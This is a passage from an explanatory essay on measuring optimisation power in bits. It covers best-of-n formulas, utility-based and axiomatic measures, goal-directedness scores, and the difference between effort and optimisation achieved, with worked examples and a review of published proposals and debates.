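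Their comparison makes all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many estimates were zero, which their error measure couldn't handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities. Those wouldn't be available for a new problem. The reference figures are also uncertain at the low end, because even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits for a one-in-a-billion token, which leaves a margin of error of more than one bit.

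In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that allows estimates of zero, and added a splitting method that works on activations. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The extrapolation method overestimated their probabilities, so it gave too few bits. Splitting was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also relies on a fitted curve for the activations, and produced some large underestimates where the curve was wrong.

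Which method did better depended on how heavily each kind of mistake was penalised. Splitting beat extrapolation on all three models when the measure was squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which amounts to squared error in bits. Extrapolation did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimated probabilities much more than overestimated ones. Overestimating the baseline probability is also the safer mistake for anyone who wants to avoid overrating an optimiser, because an underestimate inflates the score.

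*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights instead of from samples, and reports that this is much more efficient. So far, the method applies only to untrained networks with random weights.

### How many bits best-of-n achieves

Best-of-n means drawing n candidates from the baseline and keeping the best. It is a useful yardstick because its average score has an exact formula, assuming scores are continuous so that there are no ties.

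A single draw has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring more than 1 bit, a 1 in 4 chance of scoring more than 2, and so on. Light bulbs follow the same pattern if their chance of burning out never depends on their age. With these numbers, the average lifetime is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. If n such bulbs start together, the first burns out after 1.44/n on average. The next lasts a further 1.44/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which lasts a further 1.44 once it is alone. The longest-lasting bulb corresponds to the best draw, so:

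average bits of best-of-n = H_n / ln 2, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n

| n | Average bits | log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 9.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 | 19.93 |

For large n, the average is about 0.83 bits above log₂ n, and doubling n adds about one bit. Even a single untouched draw averages 1.44 bits. Individual results also vary widely. The best of 1,000 draws scores between 8.4 and 14.3 bits nine times in ten. (The KL divergence of best-of-n from the baseline is a different number, because it measures displacement.)

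A commenter on Armstrong's post about measuring optimisation power proposed treating the observed result as the best of n random options and finding the n that makes that result most likely. For a 10-bit result with continuous scores, the best-fitting n is about 1,023, so this estimate contains the same information as the bits. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26 to 3,800. A single result is weak evidence of how strong a process is, while a hundred results from the same process would usually determine n to within about 20%.

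The method also works when there are few outcomes. In the eight-outcome example from earlier, the probability that X6 is the best of n draws is (7/8)ⁿ − (6/8)ⁿ, which is highest at n = 5. For X7, the probability keeps rising with n, so no value of n fits best. A process that reaches the top-ranked outcome could be much stronger than this task can be used to measure.

A process with a fitted n of 1,000 need not have tried 1,000 options and may have found its answer directly. The commenter also warned against multiplying values of n. If one optimiser's results resemble the best of 10 draws from the baseline, and a second optimiser's results resemble the best of 10 results from the first, the second's results may not resemble the best of 100 draws from the baseline.

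### What a high score proves

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that an improbably good result can be evidence against an optimiser. Best-of-n can also be used to quantify this objection. The score uses a tail probability, the chance of doing at least this well under the baseline. The objection depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the actual result with the optimiser divided by its probability without one.

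If the suspected optimiser is a best-of-n search and scores are continuous, a result of b bits has a likelihood ratio of n(1 − 2^−b)^(n−1). For a 10-bit result, this comes to:

- about 10 for a best-of-10 search
- about 377 for a best-of-1,000 search
- about 0.6 for a best-of-10,000 search, which makes the result weak evidence against it
- practically zero for a best-of-1,000,000 search, which would almost never do so badly.

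No value of n gives a ratio much above 377, although the tail probability of 1 in 1,024 might suggest odds of about 1,000 to 1. The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting beliefs. Someone who thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a best-of-1,000 search, and otherwise expected the baseline, should raise the probability of a search to about 27% after seeing a 10-bit result.

The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's reasoning might work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. More bits would then always be stronger evidence, but the tail probability would still overstate the strength of that evidence. For example, if an optimiser is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits, a 10-bit result favours the optimiser by about 15 to 1, and a 20-bit result by about 15,000 to 1.

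An observer also has to count how many processes they checked. Someone who checks 1,024 independent processes, none of which steers anything, has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that scores 10 bits or more. If they report only the highest score, they have run a best-of-1,024 search themselves.

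## Scoring gambles and differences in value

So far, each score has described a single outcome. Someone choosing between actions doesn't yet know the outcome, so each action is a gamble, with several possible outcomes and a probability for each. They may also care how much better one outcome is than another. A ranking leaves this out, and most attempts to add it to the measure have had problems.

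### Utility functions

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the gaps between numbers show how much better one outcome is than another. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A 50/50 gamble between outcomes with utilities 0 and 4 has an expected utility of 2, so getting an outcome with utility 3 for certain is better.

The numbers come from choices between gambles. We can score the worst of three outcomes 0 and the best 4, then offer someone a gamble between those two in place of the middle outcome. We ask for the lowest chance of the best outcome at which they would accept. If they answer three in four, the middle outcome is worth 3 to them. This works only for people whose choices are consistent. As the philosopher Schwarz explains in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, John von Neumann and Oskar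 Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility has preferences that violate certain conditions, or axioms.

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply utilities of 0, 3 and 4 by ten and add ten, we get 10, 40 and 50, which lead to the same choices. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is meaningless, but the middle outcome is three-quarters of the way from worst to best on both scales. A measure of optimisation that uses utilities should therefore give the same score on both.

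Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) shows that a ranking of outcomes leaves out how much better or worse the alternatives were. If two processes reach outcomes with the same utility, and each had the same baseline probability of doing at least that well, they achieve the same number of bits. This holds even if the second process missed far better outcomes than the first did, or avoided far worse ones.

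### Why averaging the bits goes wrong

The simplest way to score a gamble is to average the bits of its outcomes, weighted by probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines an action's score this way. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote the paper, published a counterexample in a follow-up later in 2023. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely under the baseline. They score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. Getting 3 for certain therefore scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble on 0 or 4 averages 0.79. The gamble scores higher even though its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the certain outcome.

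Bit scores are even more misleading when the options are compared with doing nothing, which has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. Getting 3 for certain has a higher expected utility than doing nothing but scores fewer bits, and the gamble has a lower expected utility but scores more.

Averaging the bits amounts to maximising expected utility with the wrong utilities, because it uses each outcome's number of bits as its utility. On that scale, the middle outcome is only 37% of the way from worst to best, instead of 75%. Averaging therefore wrongly favours a gamble between 4 and 0 over a certain 3 whenever the chance of getting 4 is between 37% and 75%.

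Armstrong argued in 2012 that no simple rule of this kind can work. He used the eight equally likely outcomes from X0 to X7, with utilities from 0 to 7, and an even gamble between X4 (1 bit) and X7 (3 bits). If bits behaved like entropy, the gamble would score its average of 2 bits plus 1 bit for the uncertainty about which outcome will occur. The total of 3 bits is the same as for a guaranteed X7, which is clearly better than the gamble.

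A plain average gives the gamble 2 bits, the same as getting X6 for certain. Armstrong then raised the utility of X7 to ten trillion. This makes the gamble far better than X6 but leaves the ranking of outcomes, and therefore all the bits, unchanged. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, X6 becomes far better than the gamble, and the bits still don't change. A rule that combines only bits and probabilities gives the gamble the same score in both cases, so it can't rank the gamble above X6 in the first case and below it in the second.

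Armstrong also tried counting every possible gamble as an outcome, with all of them equally likely. Getting X7 for certain is then one of infinitely many outcomes, so its baseline probability is zero and its score is infinite. Under an averaging rule, a gamble that gives X7 with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and otherwise X0 would also have an infinite score, although almost every other gamble is better. Armstrong concluded that bits don't follow an averaging rule. This troubled him, because a gamble is supposed to represent uncertainty about outcomes and shouldn't need to be counted as an outcome itself.

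### Calculating the expected utility first

Yudkowsky had already suggested another approach in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If the measurer knows the utilities and the likely consequences of each plan, they can calculate the probability that a plan picked at random from all possible plans would have at least as high an expected utility. Suppose the possible plans are all the gambles on 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely. A quarter of them have an expected utility of at least 3, and two-thirds have at least 2. The certain 3 then scores 2 bits and the even gamble scores 0.58, so the two are ranked correctly.

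The size of these scores depends on which plans the measurer counts. If the only plans are the three certain outcomes and the even gamble, the certain 3 scores 1 bit and the gamble scores 0.42. Tyler's objection to the outcome space also applies here, and it is harder to answer for plans because few people could list all the plans open to a company or say how likely each one is.

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a version that needs no list of plans. It scores an action by how likely the baseline is to produce an outcome at least as good as the action's expected utility. A worse gamble never scores above a better one, but the two can score the same. In the three-outcome example, the certain 3, the even gamble and the baseline itself all score 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are worth more than 2. If the baseline is a bell curve, there are no ties,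 and raising expected utility by one standard deviation scores about 2.65 bits, but an action that changes nothing still scores 1 bit.

### Building the values into the formula

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried weighting the outcomes by utility. They replaced the share of probability with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, with utility measured upwards from the worst outcome. In the example, the outcome worth 4 supplies four-sevenths of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. Reaching 3 scores 0 because all the utility comes from outcomes at least that good. On average, the gamble still scores higher than the certain 3, by 0.40 bits to 0.

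Counting from the worst outcome removes the arbitrary zero and unit, but it lets an impossible outcome change the score. Suppose someone adds an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening. Reaching 4 now scores 1.58 bits and reaching 3 scores 0.58, almost the same as the ordinary bits, because all the real outcomes are about equally far above the worst one. The score therefore rises towards the ordinary score, whereas *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wrongly claims that such an outcome can make it arbitrarily low. The actual fault is just as serious, because the differences in value that the formula was meant to include now hardly affect the score.

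A commenter suggested measuring utility from the status quo instead of the worst outcome. But if the status quo means the baseline's expected utility, the gains and losses relative to it cancel out, and the formula divides by zero.

Altair's 2012 proposal drops the ranking and uses expected utility directly. He wanted a score that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, and he wanted a constant score to produce exponential growth, because optimisers can use their gains to improve themselves. He therefore divided the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value. One commenter preferred the plain rate of change. He thought exponential growth is possible only because optimisation power itself grows, so constant power should produce slower growth.

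Altair's formula depends on the zero point of the utility scale but not on its unit. Applied to a single step, it gives the certain 3 a score of 0.29, because expected utility rises from 2.33 to 3. If we add 10 to every utility, the score drops to 0.05, although nobody's preferences have changed. The score also grows without limit as the starting expected utility approaches zero. Altair disliked this jump and the absolute value, but thought there might be a natural zero because a process with no resources can't do anything. That would need a separate argument, because we can't infer a zero point from choices between gambles. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called his attempt promising but inconclusive.

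In 2021, the researcher John Wentworth found an exact link between utility and bits by converting utilities into probabilities, so that an efficient code gives better outcomes shorter strings. Each outcome's probability is 2 to the power of its utility, divided by the total for all outcomes. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 become 1, 8 and 16, or probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64%, and the strings are about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. The certain 3 needs 1.64 bits and the even gamble between 0 and 4 averages 2.64, so the better action has the shorter description.

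The descriptions differ by exactly 1 bit because the expected utilities differ by exactly 1. If we multiply every utility by ten, the difference becomes 10 bits, though the preferences stay the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that these "bits" are just units of utility. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) had already linked gains in utility to probabilities through a conversion factor that can be set freely. When the factor is close to zero, almost all the probability falls on the best outcome, and when it is very large, all outcomes become about equally likely. A commenter suggested that the scale might mean something for real systems, which choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post leaves open how anyone would find that scale.

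### What a measure should satisfy

In their follow-up, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped trying individual formulas and listed what they wanted from any measure. They assumed a finite set of outcomes, a baseline, an action that changes the probabilities, and a utility function. They then set seven requirements:

- continuity: a small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly
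- scale: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged
- shift: adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged
- zero: an action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero
- order: an action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score
- averaging: if someone picks between two actions at random, the score is the weighted average of the two actions' scores
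- interest: the measure isn't thrown off by irrelevant outcomes, and it offers insights that utilities alone don't.

The last requirement is informal. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for something like Shannon's information, which people can derive from probabilities but have found useful in its own right.

The table applies the formulas to the three-outcome example. The row for Wentworth gives the bits saved relative to the baseline. The last row divides the change in expected utility by the baseline's standard deviation, as another commenter suggested.

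| Measure | Certain 3 | Even gamble on 0 or 4 | Which of the first six it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ordinary bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | continuity, zero, order |
| Average of utility-weighted bits | 0 | 0.40 | continuity, zero, order |
| Altair's 2012 formula | 0.29 | −0.14 | shift |
| Wentworth's code lengths | 0.67 | −0.33 | scale |
| Standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 | none, unless the baseline has no spread |

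Ordinary bits break continuity because of ties. If the middle outcome's utility rises gradually from 3 to 4, reaching the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two tie, when the score drops to 0.58.

### Why the first six requirements leave so little

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure meets the first six requirements only if it has this form:

score = k × (expected utility with the action − expected utility under the baseline)

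Here k is a positive number that can depend on the baseline and the utilities, but not on the action. The proof starts from averaging, by which a gamble's score must be the average of the scores its possible outcomes would get if they were certain. If f(x) is the score of getting outcome x for certain, the measure works exactly like an expected utility with f as the utility function.

The order requirement means that f must rank all gambles in the same way as the original utilities. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, f can then differ from those utilities only in its zero point and unit. In the example, a certain 3 is exactly as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of 4 and a one-quarter chance of 0, so the two must get the same score. That places f(3) three-quarters of the way from f(0) to f(4), leaving only the zero point and unit to choose.

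Under the zero requirement, an action that leaves the baseline as it is must score zero, so we have to subtract the baseline's expected utility. The shift requirement then holds, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the difference. Under the scale requirement, k must halve if every utility doubles, which we can achieve, for example, by dividing by the gap between the best and worst utilities. Conversely, any formula of this form with a suitable k meets all six requirements.

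The result applies only when at least one outcome is better than another. If every outcome is equally good, the requirements contradict each other. Shrinking all the differences in utility leaves the score unchanged, however small they get, but the score has to be zero once they vanish, which breaks continuity.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took their result as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet the first six requirements and still be interesting, though they left open the possibility of a clever choice of k. But for a given baseline and utility function, k is the same for every action, so it can't change how any two actions compare. It matters only for comparisons between different problems, where it alone determines what counts as a lot of optimisation.

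They also suggested that future work could require the score for two steps in a row to be the sum of the scores for each step. Formulas of this form meet that requirement only if k does not depend on the baseline, because the second step starts from a different baseline. The requirement would therefore rule out dividing by the baseline's standard deviation. It would still allow dividing by the gap between the best and worst utilities, but then an imaginary disaster that widened the gap would shrink every score.

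### Which requirement to give up

In the discussion that followed, MacDermott said he would definitely keep the scale and shift requirements. Without them, two people with identical preferences could get different scores because they wrote their utilities down differently.

He was more willing to give up the zero and order requirements if someone had a good argument about what the measure is for, and a commenter had offered one. Suppose someone who wants to maximise their income can either take a menial job or get away with robbing a person at gunpoint, and the job pays more. The order requirement gives the job the higher score, even though the robbery may be much harder to pull off. The reply was that people may want to credit only useful optimisation, and that a difficult robbery that brings in little money isn't very impressive. This seems right for a measure meant to show how well a process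 served a goal. Difficulty also matters, but it should be reported as a separate number.

The remaining option is to give up averaging, as Scott Garrabrant does in his proposal based on the least disturbance that would do as well. Without averaging, a measure can score an action's whole probability distribution over outcomes, but it can't build that score from the scores of individual outcomes. A lucky result then has no score of its own unless we treat it as if it had been certain.

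*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later takes the same approach to a related question, which is how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a goal. Its example is a mouse that can walk towards some cheese or away from it, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of expected utility that the mouse could achieve, the paper finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. It then picks the one that best predicts what the mouse does, and measures how much better that prediction is than assuming the mouse moves at random.

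A mouse that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. The score of a mixed strategy is not the average of the scores of its parts. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese 60% of the time and otherwise picks a direction at random also walks towards it 80% of the time, so it scores 0.28 bits. The weighted average of 1 bit for heading straight there and 0 bits for choosing at random would be 0.6 bits.

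The measure also offers a way to set the scale. If we put the mouse's utilities straight into a formula like Wentworth's, doubling them makes a mouse that always gets the cheese seem more goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues instead choose the scale that best fits the behaviour, so doubling the utilities makes no difference. However, their basic measure breaks the order requirement. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They note that multiplying the score by −1 whenever a policy does worse than random would fix this.

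*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behaviour can't always separate pursuing a goal from being able to reach it. A mouse that wants cheese it can't reach may behave like one that wanders at random. The result also depends on which goals the measurer includes in their model of the world. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for ability by scoring random performance as 0 and the best performance the model's abilities allow as 1. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore still score 1 if it builds a tower as well as it can. This score is again a change in expected utility divided by a chosen unit, and the main difficulty is estimating what the model could have done.

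### Rankings or utilities

In 2012 Altair treated expected utility as the critical quantity, but he later defined optimisation by rankings alone. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between actions with uncertain results.

Altair gave the example of five states, ranked from A (worst) to E (best), and an agent that starts in C. It can choose a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. The second gamble becomes better if E is worth slightly more, and the first becomes better if A is worth slightly less, so the ranking alone isn't enough to choose between them. But Altair pointed out that many optimisers never face such a choice. In natural selection, mutations arise and some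 of the organisms that carry them die. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, finds the direction in which the error falls and takes a step that way. He didn't rule out that these processes could be described as maximising expected utility.

One reply suggested that the missing numbers might come from how often each outcome occurs. If a ball rolling down a hill lands in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, perhaps the large hole should count for more. The reply conceded that this is close to circular, because it derives the goal from the system's usual behaviour and then measures how well that behaviour serves the goal.

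*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that rankings are too limited even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose two agents improve the same environment over a long period. We can't average ranks over time, so we have to compare the agents at a chosen moment, or by their best, worst or median state. Which agent scores higher depends on that choice. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude agents that let things get worse for a while to achieve more later. Altair replied that he never combines states over time, because only the later state matters. If an agent values having experienced something, its memory of the experience is part of the later state and can affect that state's rank.

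That reply works for a process with a natural end point, such as a game of chess. It is less convincing for a hospital or a power station, where people care about every day of operation and no final state records all of them.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for rankings. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* compares an agent that is equally likely to reach the best or third-best state with one that is equally likely to reach the second- or fourth-best, and says that a ranking can't determine which agent is better. Converting ranks to bits allows the comparison, but the best agent is then the one with the highest expected number of bits, so the measurer is maximising a numerical reward after all.

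The criticism is slightly too broad, because a ranking is enough to compare some gambles. If the other agent reaches the second-best state only 40% of the time, the first agent is at least as likely to reach any given level of the ranking or higher, so it is better whatever the states are worth. Averaged bits always agree with the ranking in such cases. If the other agent reaches the second-best state 60% of the time, which agent is better depends on how much the states are worth. Averaged bits still favour one agent, but only by treating each state's rarity under the baseline as its value.

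## Telling effort apart from optimisation achieved

The scores so far leave out effort, and the same number of bits can cost a great deal of it or almost none.

### One password, four costs

Suppose a lock's password consists of 20 binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. There are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so anyone who opens the lock achieves 20 bits. If the lock shows only whether the whole password is right, a searcher has to try passwords one by one, which takes about 524,000 tries on average. If it checks one digit at a time, 20 tries are enough, because if 0 is wrong, the digit must be 1.

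Other locks fall in between. If the lock shows whether each block of five digits is correct, each block has 32 possibilities and takes 16.5 tries on average, so the four blocks take 66. Someone who finds the password on a note under the keyboard needs only one try.

| Method | Average tries | log₂ of tries | Bits achieved | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole password at once | 524,000 | 19.0 | 20 | 0.00004 |
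| Blocks of five digits | 66 | 6.0 | 20 | 0.3 |
| One digit at a time | 20 | 4.3 | 20 | 1 |
| Reading the note | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The methods differ in how much the searcher learns from a failed try. At the first lock, a failure rules out about one password in a million. When the lock checks one digit at a time, a failure rules out half of the remaining passwords. Ashby's thousand-component problem became manageable for the same reason, once the searcher could settle each component separately. Finding a random 20-digit password through yes-or-no answers takes at least 20 steps on average. The person with the note avoids this limit only because somebody else already selected the password and wrote it down.

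### When the number of trials matches the bits

People sometimes use "20 bits of optimisation" to mean picking the best of about a million candidates. This is roughly right for a blind search that keeps the best candidate it finds, because the best of n candidates scores, on average, about 0.83 bits above log₂ n. Every new candidate has the same chance of beating a given standard, so reaching a standard that is half as likely takes about twice as many candidates.

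The match fails when the search works differently. A search that keeps its latest candidate instead of its best averages 1.44 bits, however long it runs. One that learns from its failures can achieve far more than log₂ n bits, as in the password example.

The ranking also needs many levels between the worst and best outcomes. A run of a thousand blind tries opens the first lock about once in 1,000 runs, and a lock that stays shut scores zero. The average score is therefore about 0.02 bits, not the 10.8 given by the best-of-n formula. Even a billion tries can't score more than 20 bits, because no outcome ranks above an open lock.

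David Manheim discusses measuring bits of optimisation by the number of trials in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019). He quotes Scott Garrabrant, who was tempted to use "n bits of optimisation" for sampling 2ⁿ points but thought this described most optimisation poorly. Manheim agrees and gives the example of gradient descent, which follows the slope and is almost always far more efficient than testing random points.

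Suppose a program has to find the centre of a space with 100 coordinates, each of which can take 1,024 values. If points closer to the centre rank higher and all points are equally likely, reaching the centre counts as 1,000 bits of optimisation. A program that follows the slope and halves its distance to the centre at each step gets there in about ten steps, while blind search would need around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries.

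Manheim concludes that a long search doesn't show that the result is extreme, because the problem may be hard or the method inefficient. He also doubts that Yudkowsky's measure is practical for gradient descent, which never ranks the whole space. This makes the score hard to calculate, but its definition doesn't require the optimiser to have ranked anything. One commenter similarly said that the definition still makes sense even though the picture of optimisation as random search doesn't.

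### The dispute over exhaustive search

Bits don't measure effort, so a very crude method can get the highest possible score. Tyler complained under *Optimization* that if a measure ignores the number of evaluations, time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. He repeated the complaint in 2012 in the comments under *How to measure optimisation power*, objecting to a measure of "power" that gives full marks to a "brain-dead algorithm".

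Armstrong replied that the measure already accounts for limits on time and resources, because it is based on the outcome. Exhaustive search gets the maximum score only if it has time to finish. He imagined an AI that somebody will smash in a year if it hasn't produced anything, and said it would score zero if it relied on exhaustive search.

A search that reports nothing until it has finished achieves zero bits before then, but one that can return its best find so far does better. At a million candidates per second, a year of blind search covers about 31.5 trillion candidates and averages almost 46 bits on a finely graded ranking. That is a high score, but far below what a problem like the one with 100 coordinates allows.

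Tyler largely accepted the reply, but said that somebody still has to specify the limits. Otherwise, ten minutes and ten years of exhaustive search get different scores, and the algorithm has no score of its own. Armstrong agreed that the definition fails for an algorithm in the abstract, but thought it works for a particular system, meaning the agent together with its code, hardware and available power. This settles the objection, but it also means that a faster computer raises the score without any improvement in the method.

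Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had raised a different objection in 2008. He pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the structure is misleading. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, added that a simple problem like the first can be made as large as anyone likes without becoming harder. In the example with 100 coordinates, doubling the coordinates raises the score from 1,000 bits to 2,000. The program still needs only about ten steps, though each step takes more computation.

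One reader suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones to compare their targets. Legg answered that this is always possible, because we can list the points from best to worst and pick the first. But whoever makes the list has already solved the problem, so the conversion hides the effort instead of measuring it.

Yudkowsky replied that Legg was mixing up how difficult a problem feels, how much optimisation goes into the solution, and how much intelligence the solver uses. His example was Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers made one large effort, and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue rather than with its programmers, because Kasparov and Deep Blue both had to find good moves in every game. Deep Blue would play just as well if a much better programmer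 had found it easy to write.

Legg was not persuaded. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring the power of a mind in bits, and Legg rightly objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can score an enormous number of bits without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Yudkowsky's distinction supports using bits to record what happened, but it also means that we can infer little about the solver from a high score on one problem.

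A commenter on Armstrong's post compared two tasks. In the first, a program receives two numbers and has to find what to add to one to get the other. In the second, it receives a logical formula and has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that the whole formula is true. If each task has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers and only one is right, a correct answer scores 100 bits in both. Yet the first task is subtraction, which any calculator can do, while nobody knows a method for the second that stays fast on every formula as the number of variables grows. The commenter concluded that we can learn little about how sophisticated an algorithm is from the chance of succeeding at random.

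### Power, work and net change

Part of the dispute is about words. Tyler asked why anyone would call the number of bits a "power" when it doesn't refer to trials or time, and several writers have since used the same words for different quantities.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses "optimization power" for an input: the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. The speed of improvement is this effort divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Doubling a team of equally good designers therefore doubles Bostrom's optimization power even if recalcitrance also doubles and progress is no faster, whereas Yudkowsky's optimization power would go up only if the result got better.

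A later commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to thinking sloppily about power and effort for years. In this commenter's view, power is the effect that other people can see, whatever search produced it. Effort, also called "optimisation pressure", depends on the method and is roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses.

DragonGod, the pseudonymous author of *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, prefers "work" for the improvement between a starting state and a final one. In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance an object moves in the direction of the force, so pushing hard against a wall that doesn't move does no work. DragonGod's work is the net change in bits:

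net change in bits = log₂ (P_start / P_end)

Here P_start is the baseline probability of a result at least as good as the starting state, and P_end is the same probability for the final state. The ranking and the baseline have to stay fixed. In the example with eight equally likely outcomes, moving from X4 to X6 reduces the probability from 1/2 to 1/4, a net change of 1 bit. Moving back is a net change of −1 bit, so the round trip scores zero. This makes the measure harder to inflate with extra activity.

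Measuring net change also avoids crediting a process for a good starting position. A Rubik's Cube one quarter turn from solved scores about 61.5 bits. Making the last turn raises the score to 65.2 bits, a net change of only 3.7 bits.

Calling the quantity "work" instead of "power" removes the suggestion that it measures a general ability, since we don't expect an engine to do the same amount of work on every job. DragonGod thinks the change resolves Armstrong's objections, but the score still depends on the baseline and the outcome space, as DragonGod's own definition requires.

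Altair's *Draft* on tools for studying optimisation keeps both quantities under different names. "Absolute optimization" is the bits achieved in a state, and "relative optimization" is the net change between two states. He proposes reserving "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit of time. A process that gains 20 bits in 10 seconds then has an average power of 2 bits per second.

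Altair suggests plotting the bits over the course of a process. He describes one curve that gets worse for a while and later overtakes the others, as an investment might, and another that stays low until it suddenly rises sharply. He thinks exponentially increasing power is extremely common. By contrast, the power of blind search keeps halving. A search that tests 1,000 candidates per second averages 10.8 bits after the first second, and the next three bits take one, two and four seconds.

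Net change can also mislead, because some things improve or decline without help. Altair therefore proposes a "counterfactual" version that subtracts the average change across other states the system might have started in. If a patient's health improves by 5 bits under a new treatment, while similar patients improve by 2 without it, the treatment gets credit for 3 bits. This version also credits maintenance. A caretaker who keeps a building as it was has a net change of zero, but scores 4 bits if similar buildings without a caretaker lose 4.

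### Bits per unit of cost

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher suggesting that a system's intelligence be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should count lines of code as "lines spent", not "lines produced". Memory and processing power, Yudkowsky argued, are likewise inputs. He proposed treating intelligence as efficient optimisation, measured by dividing the optimisation achieved by the resources used. He therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards. It produced butterflies, which no human engineer can build, but it used vastly more time and material than engineers do.

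Yudkowsky's later post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, adds that intelligence requires optimisation across many domains. Deep Blue was excellent at chess and useless for anything else, and a calculator can score 100 bits at subtraction but can't solve a logical formula. The definition also answers a reader's objection that, if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful rather than less intelligent, and that if he can still get his way without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

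The corresponding formula is:

efficiency = net change in bits / cost

Effort can be measured in any unit that matters, and DragonGod suggests expressing efficiency as bits per joule of energy or bits per computing operation. The choice of unit can change which of two programs looks more efficient, because one may finish sooner while the other uses less electricity.

A single ratio can also mislead when the amounts of optimisation differ. The best of 10 random draws averages 4.23 bits, or 0.42 bits per draw. The best of 1,000 averages 10.8 bits, or 0.011 per draw. The same method looks almost 40 times less efficient when it runs for longer, because each further bit takes twice as many draws as the last. If bits per draw were the only criterion, it would always be best to stop almost immediately. A fairer test compares the effort two methods need to reach the same result, or the results they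 achieve with the same effort.

Hanson made the related objection that dividing by "resources" made little sense, even with bits as the measure of output. As an economist, he would use a production function, which gives the output of a task for every combination of inputs and shows how much increasing one input would add. It would still be hard to decide which input counts as intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that economists usually measure output in money or in quantities of similar goods, which doesn't help much when the output is a hypothesis or a design for a new drug.

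Another reader imagined an AI on a supercomputer that thinks like a third grader, and one on a phone that thinks like a second grader and uses a thousandth of the resources. People would still call the first one more intelligent. This suggests that "intelligence" ordinarily covers ability as well as efficiency, so reporting both the bits and the resources used is clearer than giving only their ratio.

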